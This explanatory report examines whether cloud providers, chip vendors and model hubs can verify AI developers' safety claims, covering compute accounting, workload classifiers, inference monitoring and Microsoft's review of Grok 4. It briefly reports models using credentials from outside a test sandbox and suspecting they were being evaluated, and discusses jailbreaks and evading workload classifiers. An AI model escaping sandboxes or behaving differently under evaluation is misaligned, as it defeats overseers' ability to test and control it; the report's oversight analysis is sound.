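# Can cloud providers, chip vendors and model hubs verify AI developers' safety claims?

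## Safety claims and the companies between developers and users

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable current AI models or ones close to them. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, a long report on what the model can do, how they tested it and which safeguards surround it. Much of a system card consists of safety claims, which are statements about a model's capabilities, behaviour, safeguards, security or testing that the developer asks others to rely on. Verifying a claim means gathering evidence, independent of the developer's word, that it is true or false.

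Companies that supply chips, rent out computing, host models or distribute model files stand between the developer and the user, and they handle the model or the machines it runs on. Some proposals would have these intermediaries check on developers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes one in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and computing providers would confirm the notification before granting access to large amounts of computing. How much more an intermediary could verify depends on its place in the supply chain and the kind of claim.

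### From chip to customer

This section uses Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, as its example. The supply chain begins with the companies that design AI chips and with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced ones, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. A developer then needs a training cluster, which is many thousands of chips wired together in data centres. Developers often rent clusters from cloud providers, which are companies that rent out computing. Some use neoclouds, which are cloud providers that specialise in AI chips.

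This early part of the chain is hard to trace for Fable 5.2. The passage on training in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, covers data sources and the conduct of Anthropic's web crawler but names no chip or data centre. Anthropic said in October 2025 that it used chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and that Amazon was its primary training partner. The only hardware detail for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comes second-hand from a personal notes site, where bayesiansapien's *GPT-5.5* (2026) lists Nvidia's GB200.

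Further along the chain, Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 directly and also, as Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports, through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The cloud products include Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). In these managed model services, the cloud provider hosts the model and the customer calls it. The customer may be a bank or a software firm that builds the model into its own product, in which case the final user never deals with Anthropic. If the arrangements of 2025 still hold, Amazon acts at three points in this chain by designing chips, renting out the training cluster and reselling the finished model.

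Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations must apply for access to Mythos, which has looser ones. Model hubs, websites such as Hugging Face where developers publish model files for download, don't distribute either one, because Anthropic keeps the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) private. Hubs matter for models with open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter.

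### Five kinds of claim

A capability claim is a claim that a model cannot do something. For example, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross its CB-2 threshold, which a model would cross if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Evidence for such a claim comes from capable people trying hard to make the model succeed with its safeguards off. Anthropic had experts develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, which means help that saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the score for help at the level of a world-leading specialist.

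An independent team could repeat that exercise, but it could not prove that the model lacks the capability, since a more skilled team might get more out of the same model. Anthropic says that it holds its judgment with some uncertainty. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, it makes a similar claim about cyberattacks, reporting "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities, which describes what the tests found. Outsiders also need to know where the threshold is. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 stays below CB-2 but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Until Anthropic answers that, outsiders can check the scores but not whether they put the model below CB-2.

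A safeguard claim is a claim that a model, or the filters around it, will refuse a certain request. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable's filters block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A single working jailbreak can refute a safeguard claim, but failed attempts only make it more credible, however many there are. A tester needs access to the product and some skill, but not the developer's internal records, which is why a reseller such as Amazon could test Fable 5 for itself.

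Claims that compare safeguards take more evidence to verify. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing and that its safeguards are just as robust. Anthropic's usage records would be enough to check the first claim, but someone would have to run the same attacks against both versions to check the second.

A process claim states which tests the developer ran, on which version, and with whose help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company used only automated tests for chemical and biological risk because it judged that Opus 5 did not push capabilities beyond Mythos 5. The company held no expert red-teaming sessions, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help, and no uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform with the model than without it. It also did no dedicated red-teaming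 for chemical weapons. An auditor could verify all of this from dated logs, raw outputs and interviews with staff, but readers would still know no more about the chemical risk.

Tests that did take place can leave the same gap, because an auditor could confirm the tests and their scores without learning whether the model is safe. In one automated test, a model has to design DNA fragments that evade the screening systems of gene-synthesis companies and assemble into a virus. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten pathogens, but in the same passage doubts that the scores meaningfully indicate whether the designs would work. The grader may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would not produce a functioning virus. In another test, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored within the range that Anthropic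 associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test appeared saturated, meaning too easy to tell strong models apart.

The developer's conclusion may also rest on something outside the main set of tests. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, and slightly better on some. But Anthropic judged Opus 5 the weaker model, and gave as an example three runs in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design campaign. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early snapshot of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in its first run and none in its second. Anyone who reran only the automated tests would have reproduced Anthropic's numbers but missed the part of its reasoning that relied on these three runs.

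A security claim is a claim that the developer protects something, usually the weights, from theft or tampering. Anthropic lists security controls against weight theft among the protections that it believes keep the risk from models like Mythos 5.1 low. Nobody can test such a claim by prompting the model. The evidence consists of access logs, staff permissions, the storage design and the results of staged break-ins, and the cloud provider that stores the weights holds some of it. A thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place, so a developer can keep making the claim in good faith after it has become false.

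An identity claim is the claim that the model on sale is the one that was tested. Every other claim about a released model depends on it, and system cards show that "the same model" can be a loose description. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, yet several of the biology scores come from an earlier snapshot without safeguards. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it inferred how aligned the model was from tests of Mythos 5, reasoning that the underlying model was the same. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI (2026) generally treats that model's safety results as strong proxies for those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same underlying model with more computing at the time of use. OpenAI tests Pro separately where it thinks the difference could matter.

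These substitutions may be reasonable, and the developers disclose them, but they mean that matching weights are only part of the evidence. A verifier would also have to establish which filters, instructions and settings surround the weights, and whether the model answers every request. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, for example, an older model replies instead (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). One technical aid is attestation, in which hardware cryptographically signs a statement about which chip, software or model is running.

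The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that many properties of frontier models are difficult for even their own developers to verify. It says outsiders could verify some things now or soon, such as the amount, use and location of computing, the origin of training data, and compliance with testing and mitigation protocols. These examples are all facts about machines and procedures, and they don't include the claims that most concern the public, such as that a model is unable to help build a weapon or will refuse to.

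### Four activities that share a vocabulary

In the AI industry, "verification" often means checking customers. Anthropic uses its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program to decide which organisations may use Mythos. Both are know-your-customer checks, in which a supplier establishes who a customer is and what the service is for. A perfect check of this kind would keep the model away from criminals, but it would not make any statement in the system card more certain.

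Testing a model provides evidence of how it behaves under particular conditions. Before releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tested the model in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), most of which could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. However, the outputs of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than those of any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

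An audit examines the company as well as its models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. They argue that testing models is insufficient because risk also arises from hardware, governance and models that a developer uses only internally. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it.

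Enforcement means acting on a rule, for example by refusing a sale, suspending an account or imposing a fine. It can rest on a simple fact. In the notification scheme that the UN board describes, a cloud provider would confirm that the developer had notified the authorities and withhold computing if it had not. The provider would not have to assess the model. The board cites similar precedents: airlines verify passenger lists, banks verify identities, and computing companies supply information to help prevent the spread of child sexual abuse material. These precedents support making intermediaries check customers and enforce rules, but they give much weaker support for asking an intermediary to judge whether a developer's product is safe.

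### Who does the checking

Product standards distinguish checkers by their interest in the result. In first-party checking, the developer examines its own model. Anthropic disclosed that it ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house. In second-party checking, a company with an interest in using or reselling the model examines it, as a car maker inspects the brakes it buys. In third-party checking, the examiner did not make the model and has no interest in using or selling it.

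Self-certification means that others accept the developer's own declaration of safety as sufficient. A developer that tests its own model thoroughly is not self-certifying if a regulator or customer still requires outside evidence.

A cloud provider that resells a model is a second party. It has reasons to examine the model closely, because its name is on the service and its customers will complain to it when something goes wrong. But it also earns money when customers use the model, and the developer may be one of its largest tenants. If it found a problem, it would lose sales and perhaps a business partner. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of commercial influence, to disclose financial relationships and to observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and audit work. A provider cannot be free of commercial influence while it resells the developer's model.

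Brundage and colleagues note that independent third parties often lack the access they would need to assess risk, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. A cloud provider may already host the weights that an outside evaluator has to negotiate to see. Its evidence could therefore be better than an independent tester's, even though its motives are more mixed. Readers of its findings would want to know about both its evidence and its motives.

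That leaves three questions about Amazon, Nvidia, Hugging Face and the other companies along the chain: what they can find out about a model that its developer has not told them, what they can do if a claim turns out to be false, and whether they have a reason to look.

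## What each intermediary can observe

A company that rents out machines can measure how many are running and how heavily they are used. A company that serves the model to customers also handles their prompts and the model's answers. No intermediary automatically receives the developer's internal test results, which are the evidence for much of a system card.

### Four positions in the chain

In the most basic form of cloud service, "bare metal", the provider rents out whole computers and the customer runs all the software. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what the provider can still observe. It bills by time, so it knows which chips the customer has and for how long. It also runs the network and supplies the electricity, so it can measure power draw, traffic between computers, and traffic in and out of the data centre. If the provider keeps a layer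 of its own software on each machine, it can also measure activity inside the machine, such as how busy each chip is.

Cloud providers do not normally see a customer's code, training data or weights. They can measure how much data entered the cluster, but cannot tell whether it was novels or virus genomes. Their terms of service generally bar them from looking at customers' content without permission, except to maintain the machines or when the law requires it.

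The operator of a managed model service can observe the model's behaviour more directly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock documented their services in May 2026. All four count the tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in each request and link requests to an account. The operator can also send its own test prompts to the hosted model. But training finished before the model reached the service, so the operator knows only what the developer shares about the training data and the developer's tests.

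A chip vendor knows what it sold and to whom, but currently learns little about what happens to a chip after the sale. Nvidia's H100 chip has built-in counters for operations, memory access and power, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and the company running the machine reads them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that proper metering on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

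A model hub holds the files a developer published, so it can open the weights and test them, as can anyone who downloads them. It can also count downloads, but it doesn't see the prompts and outputs of copies that people run on their own machines.

The table sets these positions against the five kinds of claim, assuming that the developer gives no special help.

| Intermediary | Capability | Safeguard | Process | Security | Identity |
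|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of bare machines | Sees the size of the training run, not the model's abilities | No view | Can confirm how much computing the developer used and when, not which tests it ran | Holds records of physical access and network traffic for its own site | Cannot tell which model is running |
| Managed model service | Can test the hosted model, usually with safeguards on | Can attack the product that customers use | Knows only what the developer shares | Holds access records for its own copy of the weights | Knows which files it serves, not whether the developer tested the same ones |
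| Chip vendor | No view | No view | Can confirm that the developer bought enough chips | Can vouch for the chip's security features, not for how the developer uses them | Can build in the means for attestation |
| Model hub | Can test open weights | Can test the refusals trained into the model, not filters added elsewhere | Sees only what the developer posts | Can protect its files from tampering; published weights are no longer secret | Can fingerprint its files, not the copies people run |

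Cloud providers can observe little about a developer's safety testing process, even when the developer runs its tests on rented machines. A safety test mostly consists of a model answering prompts, so its power use and network traffic look much like those of ordinary use. Heim and colleagues conclude that, without access to the customer's code or data, a provider cannot currently confirm that a particular test took place.

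### Know-your-customer checks and four roles for providers

The idea of using cloud providers as checkpoints owes much to two papers. The earlier one, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), addressed a gap in US export controls, which restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China but did not stop Chinese customers from renting the same chips over the internet. It proposed that cloud providers check their customers' identities much as banks do, an approach Microsoft had already called for.

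Under the scheme, a provider would add up the hours that each customer's chips ran and convert the total into operations (individual multiplications and additions). Checks would apply to customers above a threshold, initially about the amount of computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold would give the provider time to act. The provider would establish who directed and ultimately owned the customer, compare the answers with government registries, and ask what the computing was for. It would report high-risk customers to the government and cut off any customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks.

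Egan and Heim chose chip-hours because providers already count them for billing and can do so without reading anyone's data. They admit that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. They also suggest that providers could ask developers to confirm that they are following the safety commitments AI companies made to the White House, if those commitments became mandatory. But this wouldn't verify developers' safety claims, because the confirmation would come from the developers themselves.

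Heim and colleagues widened the proposal in 2024 to give providers four roles. As securers, providers would protect weights and data from theft. As record keepers, they would keep records of how much computing each customer used, which investigators could consult after an accident. As verifiers, they would check customers' identities and whether their computing use matched what they had declared. As enforcers, they would restrict or cut off computing for customers who broke the rules.

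The paper rates some of these roles as much more feasible than others. Record keeping is highly feasible, because billing already requires most of the records. Security measures are probably good enough against opportunistic thieves but not against well-resourced experts such as state-backed hackers. Providers can easily suspend an account, but they cannot block one particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. They can verify only a customer's identity and the type and amount of computing the customer uses.

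President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI adopted part of this agenda. It directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained very large models, and it required developers to report their own training runs above 10^26 operations. It didn't say how anyone would check the developers' reports. Heim and colleagues thought cloud providers were the natural candidates for that job. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

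The proposals have since influenced research more than regulation. In the hardware paper, published in April 2026, Ansari found that the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and none had set up an independent technical way to verify them. Ansari rates billing records as usable now, so the data that providers would need already exists. Ansari rates customer checks lower, mainly because a customer turned away by one provider can go to another.

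### Recognising a training run

A provider that has counted a customer's chip-hours still doesn't know what the customer did with them. It could have trained one large model, trained many small ones, or served an existing model to the public. Workload classification is the attempt to tell these apart from the outside. Heim and colleagues suggest a process with four steps:

1. The provider lists the hardware set-ups it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. There may be only a few.
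2. It runs or simulates known jobs on each set-up and records their power use, network traffic and chip activity. Providers with similar equipment could pool this data.
3. It finds the features that mark out each kind of job, either by setting thresholds by hand or by training a machine-learning classifier, and tests them on the recorded data.
4. When a customer asks for one of the listed set-ups, the provider verifies the customer's identity, asks what the machines are for, and compares the answer with the classifier's result. It investigates further where the classifier is unsure.

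The method works only if training leaves a recognisable pattern. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic between the machines and little to the internet. A public chatbot has to exchange data with its users all day. Six commercial providers told the researchers that they often already collected such data to improve their services.

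Published results are encouraging but come from easier conditions than a commercial provider would face. One set of classifiers, using readings from more than 3,000 jobs on an MIT research cluster, distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues caution that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves on a small range of hardware, so the software was probably more uniform than a commercial provider's would be.

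They also warn that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are frontier training runs, and its classifier is right 95% of the time about both frontier runs and other jobs. It would catch nine or ten of the frontier runs but also flag about 50 of the other 990 jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. The customer's declaration and the follow-up investigation therefore matter as much as the classifier.

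The accuracy figure also may not hold if a customer tries to fool the classifier, for example by changing how its software represents numbers, sending misleading traffic to outside networks, or deliberately using the chips inefficiently. Ansari's hardware paper reports that nobody has systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion. Wasting computing is expensive, though, on a run that costs tens of millions of dollars. The customer also can't easily hide how many chips it rented or for how long, because its bill shows both.

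### Measuring the size of a run

Once a provider knows or suspects that a customer is training a model, it can estimate the size of the run. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. Suppose that a developer reports a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2023 order, and that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the H100's peak speed. The provider would expect the following:

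- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million chip-hours
- 69 million ÷ 100,000 chips = about 694 hours, or 29 days

The developer's figure is credible if the provider's records show 100,000 chips running at full load for 29 days. If they show only 20 million chip-hours, the developer can't have done the whole run there, because even at peak speed the chips would have performed only about 7 × 10^25 operations. With the threshold set at 10^26 operations, Egan and Heim's scheme would issue its warnings on about day 14 and day 23.

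The estimate depends heavily on how efficiently the chips worked. Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10^26 operations would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days. That is about 130 million chip-hours, nearly twice the figure above, because it implies that each chip would perform only about 2 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A provider can narrow the range by measuring chip activity, memory traffic or power instead of assuming a speed.

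Even an exact total of a customer's operations gives only an upper limit for any single run, because developers also try out designs and discard versions. Egan and Heim note that total use may be two to four times what the actual training needs. A customer that used 10^26 operations in all may therefore have trained a final model with as little as 2.5 × 10^25.

None of these numbers measures the model's safety. Two developers could each use 69 million chip-hours and receive identical bills, even if one removed pathogen research from the training data and tested the model for months while the other did neither. Later training on a small dataset could remove the model's refusals and add almost nothing to the total. Compute accounting can help a regulator decide which models its rules cover, but the regulator needs other evidence to decide whether a developer has met them.

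### Work that a provider cannot see

This approach is weaker when the developer doesn't rent from an independent provider. Google, for example, builds data centres for its own AI products. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and provider that belong to the same firm, or are close partners, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both profit from rapid progress. They cite Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic as examples of close partnerships. A regulator could send its own inspectors to read the same meters, but it would need the power to enter the data centre and the expertise to interpret the readings.

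A developer can also split its work between providers so that none of them sees the whole, much as bank customers split large cash deposits to stay below the US reporting threshold of $10,000. Heim and colleagues think this would be hard at the frontier. Each new generation of models tends to need about ten times as much computing power as the last, so if the threshold were just above current models, a developer building the next generation would have to find more than ten large providers. However, a developer whose run only slightly exceeds the threshold would need just two.

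Providers could catch some of this by tracking how fast a customer uses computing power, as well as how much it uses in total. A customer that trains half a model with one company and half with another may never reach the threshold for total use at either, but its rate of use would stand out at both. Providers could also compare records. Competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other, but Egan and Heim suggest a cryptographic method that would let providers find the customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists.

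Distributed training could take splitting much further. Developers normally put their chips in one place because the chips must constantly exchange data, but newer methods need far less communication. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates training runs spread over many small sites with ordinary internet connections. The simulated runs exceeded every existing or proposed training threshold while each site stayed too small to fall under any proposed registration rule, although the cost rose steeply at the largest scales.

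The evidence for this objection is mostly extrapolation. The largest published run of the kind Rahman studied used about 5 × 10^23 operations, roughly a two-hundredth of 10^26, and Rahman calls the uncertainty above 10^26 substantial. The paper recommends registries of AI chips, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections, which don't depend on finding a single large data center. The objection matters a great deal to a regulator looking for a hidden model, but much less to someone checking a system card, because the developer has already announced the model.

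Customers can also hide their code and data from the provider through confidential computing, which uses encryption and runs the work in a hardware-protected area that the machine's operator cannot read. The provider can still count the chips and hours used. The same hardware may eventually let customers prove selected facts about their work through attestation.

Privacy is a smaller obstacle to monitoring training than to monitoring what people ask a finished model. Only a few customers rent computing on the scale of these training runs, and they are companies, whereas data-protection laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals. Those companies still have trade secrets, and some of the more detailed readings could expose information about their data.

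### Monitoring a model in use

What happens after training also matters, because a finished model can do more if it reasons for longer, tries a problem many times, or works inside software that lets it use tools. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) illustrates this with a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in one design but only 10^24 in another that uses more computing on each answer. At the speed assumed earlier, training the second model on 100,000 chips would take about seven hours, compared with 29 days for the first. Ansari points out that the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the revoked US order don't count the computing a model uses when it runs, which engineers call inference.

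Ansari lists 20 ways to govern inference. Six monitor it, seven verify what monitoring finds, and seven restrict what the model or its users can do. Ansari rates 15 of them "currently deployable", which means only that at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. These 15 include counting tokens, limiting how fast a customer can send requests, and recording which region handled a request. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, and a second person who re-rated seven of them agreed exactly on five.

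The high ratings hold only if the company serving the model cooperates. Ansari found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself. Even the established tools can fall short of verification. A regional log, for example, records where the provider routed a request, not which physical chip answered it. "Capability-evaluation reporting" is the item on the list closest to checking a system card, but Ansari notes that it is descriptive and not independent. In practice, the developer publishes its own test results.

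Monitoring use is also harder in practice. A provider can get to know the few customers who rent a huge cluster for weeks, but a model service receives enormous numbers of small requests, many of them from software. Someone planning an attack can spread the work over several sessions and accounts so that each request looks harmless. To spot the pattern, a company has to store prompts and outputs and compare them over time, and the prompts may contain medical records, legal advice or unreleased financial results.

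Anthropic ran into this conflict with its own customers. It had let some of them choose zero data retention, under which it analysed prompts and answers and then discarded them. When it released Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days. Many banks and other regulated companies said they could not easily use a model on those terms. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to introduce in phases that autumn.

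Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a monitoring system in which the customer can store the activity records in its own cloud account and encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen passwords. They send any alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate, and customers can choose to have no Anthropic employee review the material. The company says that customers who buy through Amazon, Google or Microsoft will get equivalent controls. OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack, a technology news site.

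With customer-managed encryption keys, a cloud provider may store the records, but the customer controls access to them. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that the cloud provider's audit logs list every operation Anthropic performs with a customer's key. The provider could give these logs to an auditor to help show that the monitoring system was reading the records, though not that it would recognise an attack.

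The design suits a bank that worries about stolen passwords or a dishonest employee. It offers less protection if the customer itself is misusing the model, because the alert goes to the customer and Anthropic's announcement names no other recipient. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic has not said how long the rolling window is, so outsiders can't judge whether an attacker could escape notice by working slowly. Because each customer investigates its own alerts, an auditor measuring how often the safeguards fail in real use would need many companies to cooperate, including some that are legally required to keep the details private.

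## Testing a model before offering it to cloud customers

A cloud provider that resells other companies' models can test a model before listing it in the catalogue for customers, a step called pre-listing review. No customer has built software on the model at this stage, so the provider can still delay, restrict or reject it without breaking anyone's product.

### From hand-over to decision

The developer gives the provider a runnable copy of the model and documents that describe it. For example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, writes model cards for its Grok models, and Microsoft's catalogue refers customers to them for details of xAI's tests and safeguards. Customers can't always tell whose evidence they are reading. Microsoft's catalogue page for *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists tests of refusals, deception and harmful actions by AI agents, and mentions "internal benchmarks", which could be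 xAI's or Microsoft's. It also notes that no public summary of the training data is available.

The provider then runs its own checks, some of them on the model's files. VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* reports that Microsoft scans prominent models for malware, backdoors and signs of tampering. A clean scan means that the files are probably safe to run, but it is not evidence about what the model will write. To test that, the provider uses safety benchmarks, which score the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, and red-teaming, in which testers can adapt their prompts to the model's answers.

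Microsoft's most detailed account of such tests covers one of its own models, the image generator MAI-Image-1. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), testers began with the model alone and found that it produced some harmful images, especially in response to jailbreaks. They then switched on filters that screen both the prompt and the finished image, tested the combination with a collection of hostile prompts, added detectors for borderline cases, and ran a public benchmark. In a last round on child safety, they made the filters more sensitive, which also blocked some harmless images. Testing with the filters off and then on shows how much of the product's safety comes from the model and how much from the filters.

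Microsoft sorts its launches by risk before deciding how closely to review them. Employees answer a few factual questions, and an automated system assigns the requirements that apply. A separate team handles "sensitive uses", such as systems that could seriously injure someone or affect access to healthcare. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, while its specialist AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. The periods only partly overlap, but the gap between the two figures suggests that the Red Team doesn't test most launches individually.

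After reviewing a model, a provider can list it for everyone, as Microsoft did in May 2025 when it opened Grok 3 to customers as a free two-week preview. The provider can also turn on its own filters when it lists a model, as Microsoft did with Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, or offer the model to a few selected customers first.

The cloud provider's remaining option is to refuse the model, but outsiders can rarely observe a refusal. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* noted that Oracle sold Grok 4 but Amazon Bedrock did not. Amazon may have rejected the model, or it may have had no agreement with xAI to sell it.

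### What the host tests and what it leaves to others

Microsoft has reviewed OpenAI's models most consistently. Its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* says the company reviewed and red-teamed every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service in 2024. When Microsoft built a voice feature on OpenAI's GPT-4o, internal and external red teams attacked the underlying model and the finished product, with and without extra safeguards. One risk was that the system would imitate a real person's voice, so Microsoft added a mechanism to block speech that differed too much from the voices on offer.

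Microsoft also said it had red-teamed R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, before hosting it. That review was unusually quick. Çıtak (2025), in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*, relays a report by the technology site The Verge that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had hurried the testing and release.

Customers must do much of the remaining work. Microsoft says that no scan can detect every malicious action, and that customers must decide whether to trust a model's developer, as they would with any outside software library. In its guidance on AI services, Microsoft says it shares responsibility for a model's design, tuning and integration with the customer, who must also set usage policies and review processes. A bank that buys a model through Azure can therefore rely on Microsoft for some tests of the model's behaviour, but Microsoft does not promise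 that it repeated the tests in the developer's system card.

Amazon and Google also sell Anthropic's models, but their practices may differ from Microsoft's. Amazon's test of Fable 5 shows that the company can attack a model it hosts, but doesn't show that it does so before offering each model to customers.

The host's filters make its test results harder to compare with the developer's claims. Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's filter, uses separate AI models to detect harmful text and images and score their severity. Grok therefore has different safeguards on Azure than in xAI's own app. If Microsoft's filtered service blocks a request, Microsoft learns little about whether xAI's app would block it too.

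Even a single instruction can greatly change a model's behavior. When Microsoft tested its own Phi-4 Multimodal model, the model inferred sensitive attributes, such as personality or country of origin, from people's voices in 27% of test prompts. After the testers added an instruction not to do this, the rate fell to 0.4%.

### Grok 4 on Azure

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, days after its Grok chatbot had posted praise of Hitler on the social network X. Microsoft offers most new OpenAI models as soon as they come out, but it made no announcement about Grok 4. In August, The Verge reported on the delay in *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*. The posts had alarmed people inside Microsoft, according to the article, and the company had red-teamed the model throughout July. One source described some of the early red-team reports as "very ugly". Microsoft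 was now preparing a private preview for a handful of customers.

The Verge's account relies largely on unnamed sources. The reporter introduces the alarm inside Microsoft and the size of the preview with "I'm told", and the July red-teaming with "I understand". The phrase "very ugly" comes from one person and doesn't show what the testers asked or how often the model failed. Çıtak reports that Microsoft declined to provide a statement from a named spokesperson.

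Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all Azure customers in late September, about eleven weeks after xAI released it. Microsoft was already selling smaller, faster versions and had published their prices by 24 September (Microsoft, 2025). In its announcement, Microsoft said it had worked with xAI over the previous month to improve the model's "responsible design" and had run safety tests and compliance checks on it. Content Safety was on by default and included in the price. Microsoft told customers to add their own checks and monitor the model's outputs.

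The announcement promoted Grok 4's performance with results from Microsoft's own benchmarking service but referred readers to the catalogue for safety information. The catalogue page, Microsoft's *Grok 4*, reports that the company's evaluations found the model "less aligned" than the others it had evaluated and sold directly, with a higher risk of producing harmful content and lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks.

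This is the best evidence in the case, because Microsoft published an unflattering result under its own name about a product it was selling. The result fits the unnamed source's account of poor early tests. But Microsoft's summary contains no scores, so outsiders can't tell how much the model improved between July and September. The test results may not have been the only reason for the delay. Tom's Hardware suggested that Grok's public behaviour contributed, though this was the reporter's inference.

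Microsoft's review changed how it sold Grok 4 but did not keep the model out of the catalogue. The same happened with a later version. Microsoft says on that model's page, *Grok 4.20 Reasoning*, that the model was "less safe" in its tests than the other models it sold directly, with higher risks of hateful, sexual and violent content. Such warnings are useful to customers because a host can run the same tests on models from competing developers. A developer's own system card may not include that comparison, and customers would find it expensive to make themselves.

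### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft had a more formal arrangement with OpenAI, in which both companies reviewed a model before release. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two had established the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. A model that reached an agreed capability threshold had to go to the board before it was first released or used in further products.

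The board's review included finding out what the model could do. Staff recorded in detail how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, using test attacks on the model and outside evaluations where appropriate. Microsoft said several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process. After the board's review, Microsoft did a separate safety review of each product that used the model, because it could add safeguards at that stage and measure their effect.

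As described, this was a stronger check than the one on Grok 4 because it explicitly covered capabilities and drew on the developer's records as well as the host's. But Microsoft's description of the process gave no threshold values, so outsiders still couldn't tell which models should have gone to the board.

In 2022, Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on people in India through Bing without telling them which model they were using. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and the joint board had not cleared it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) relays this account from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which was based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews.

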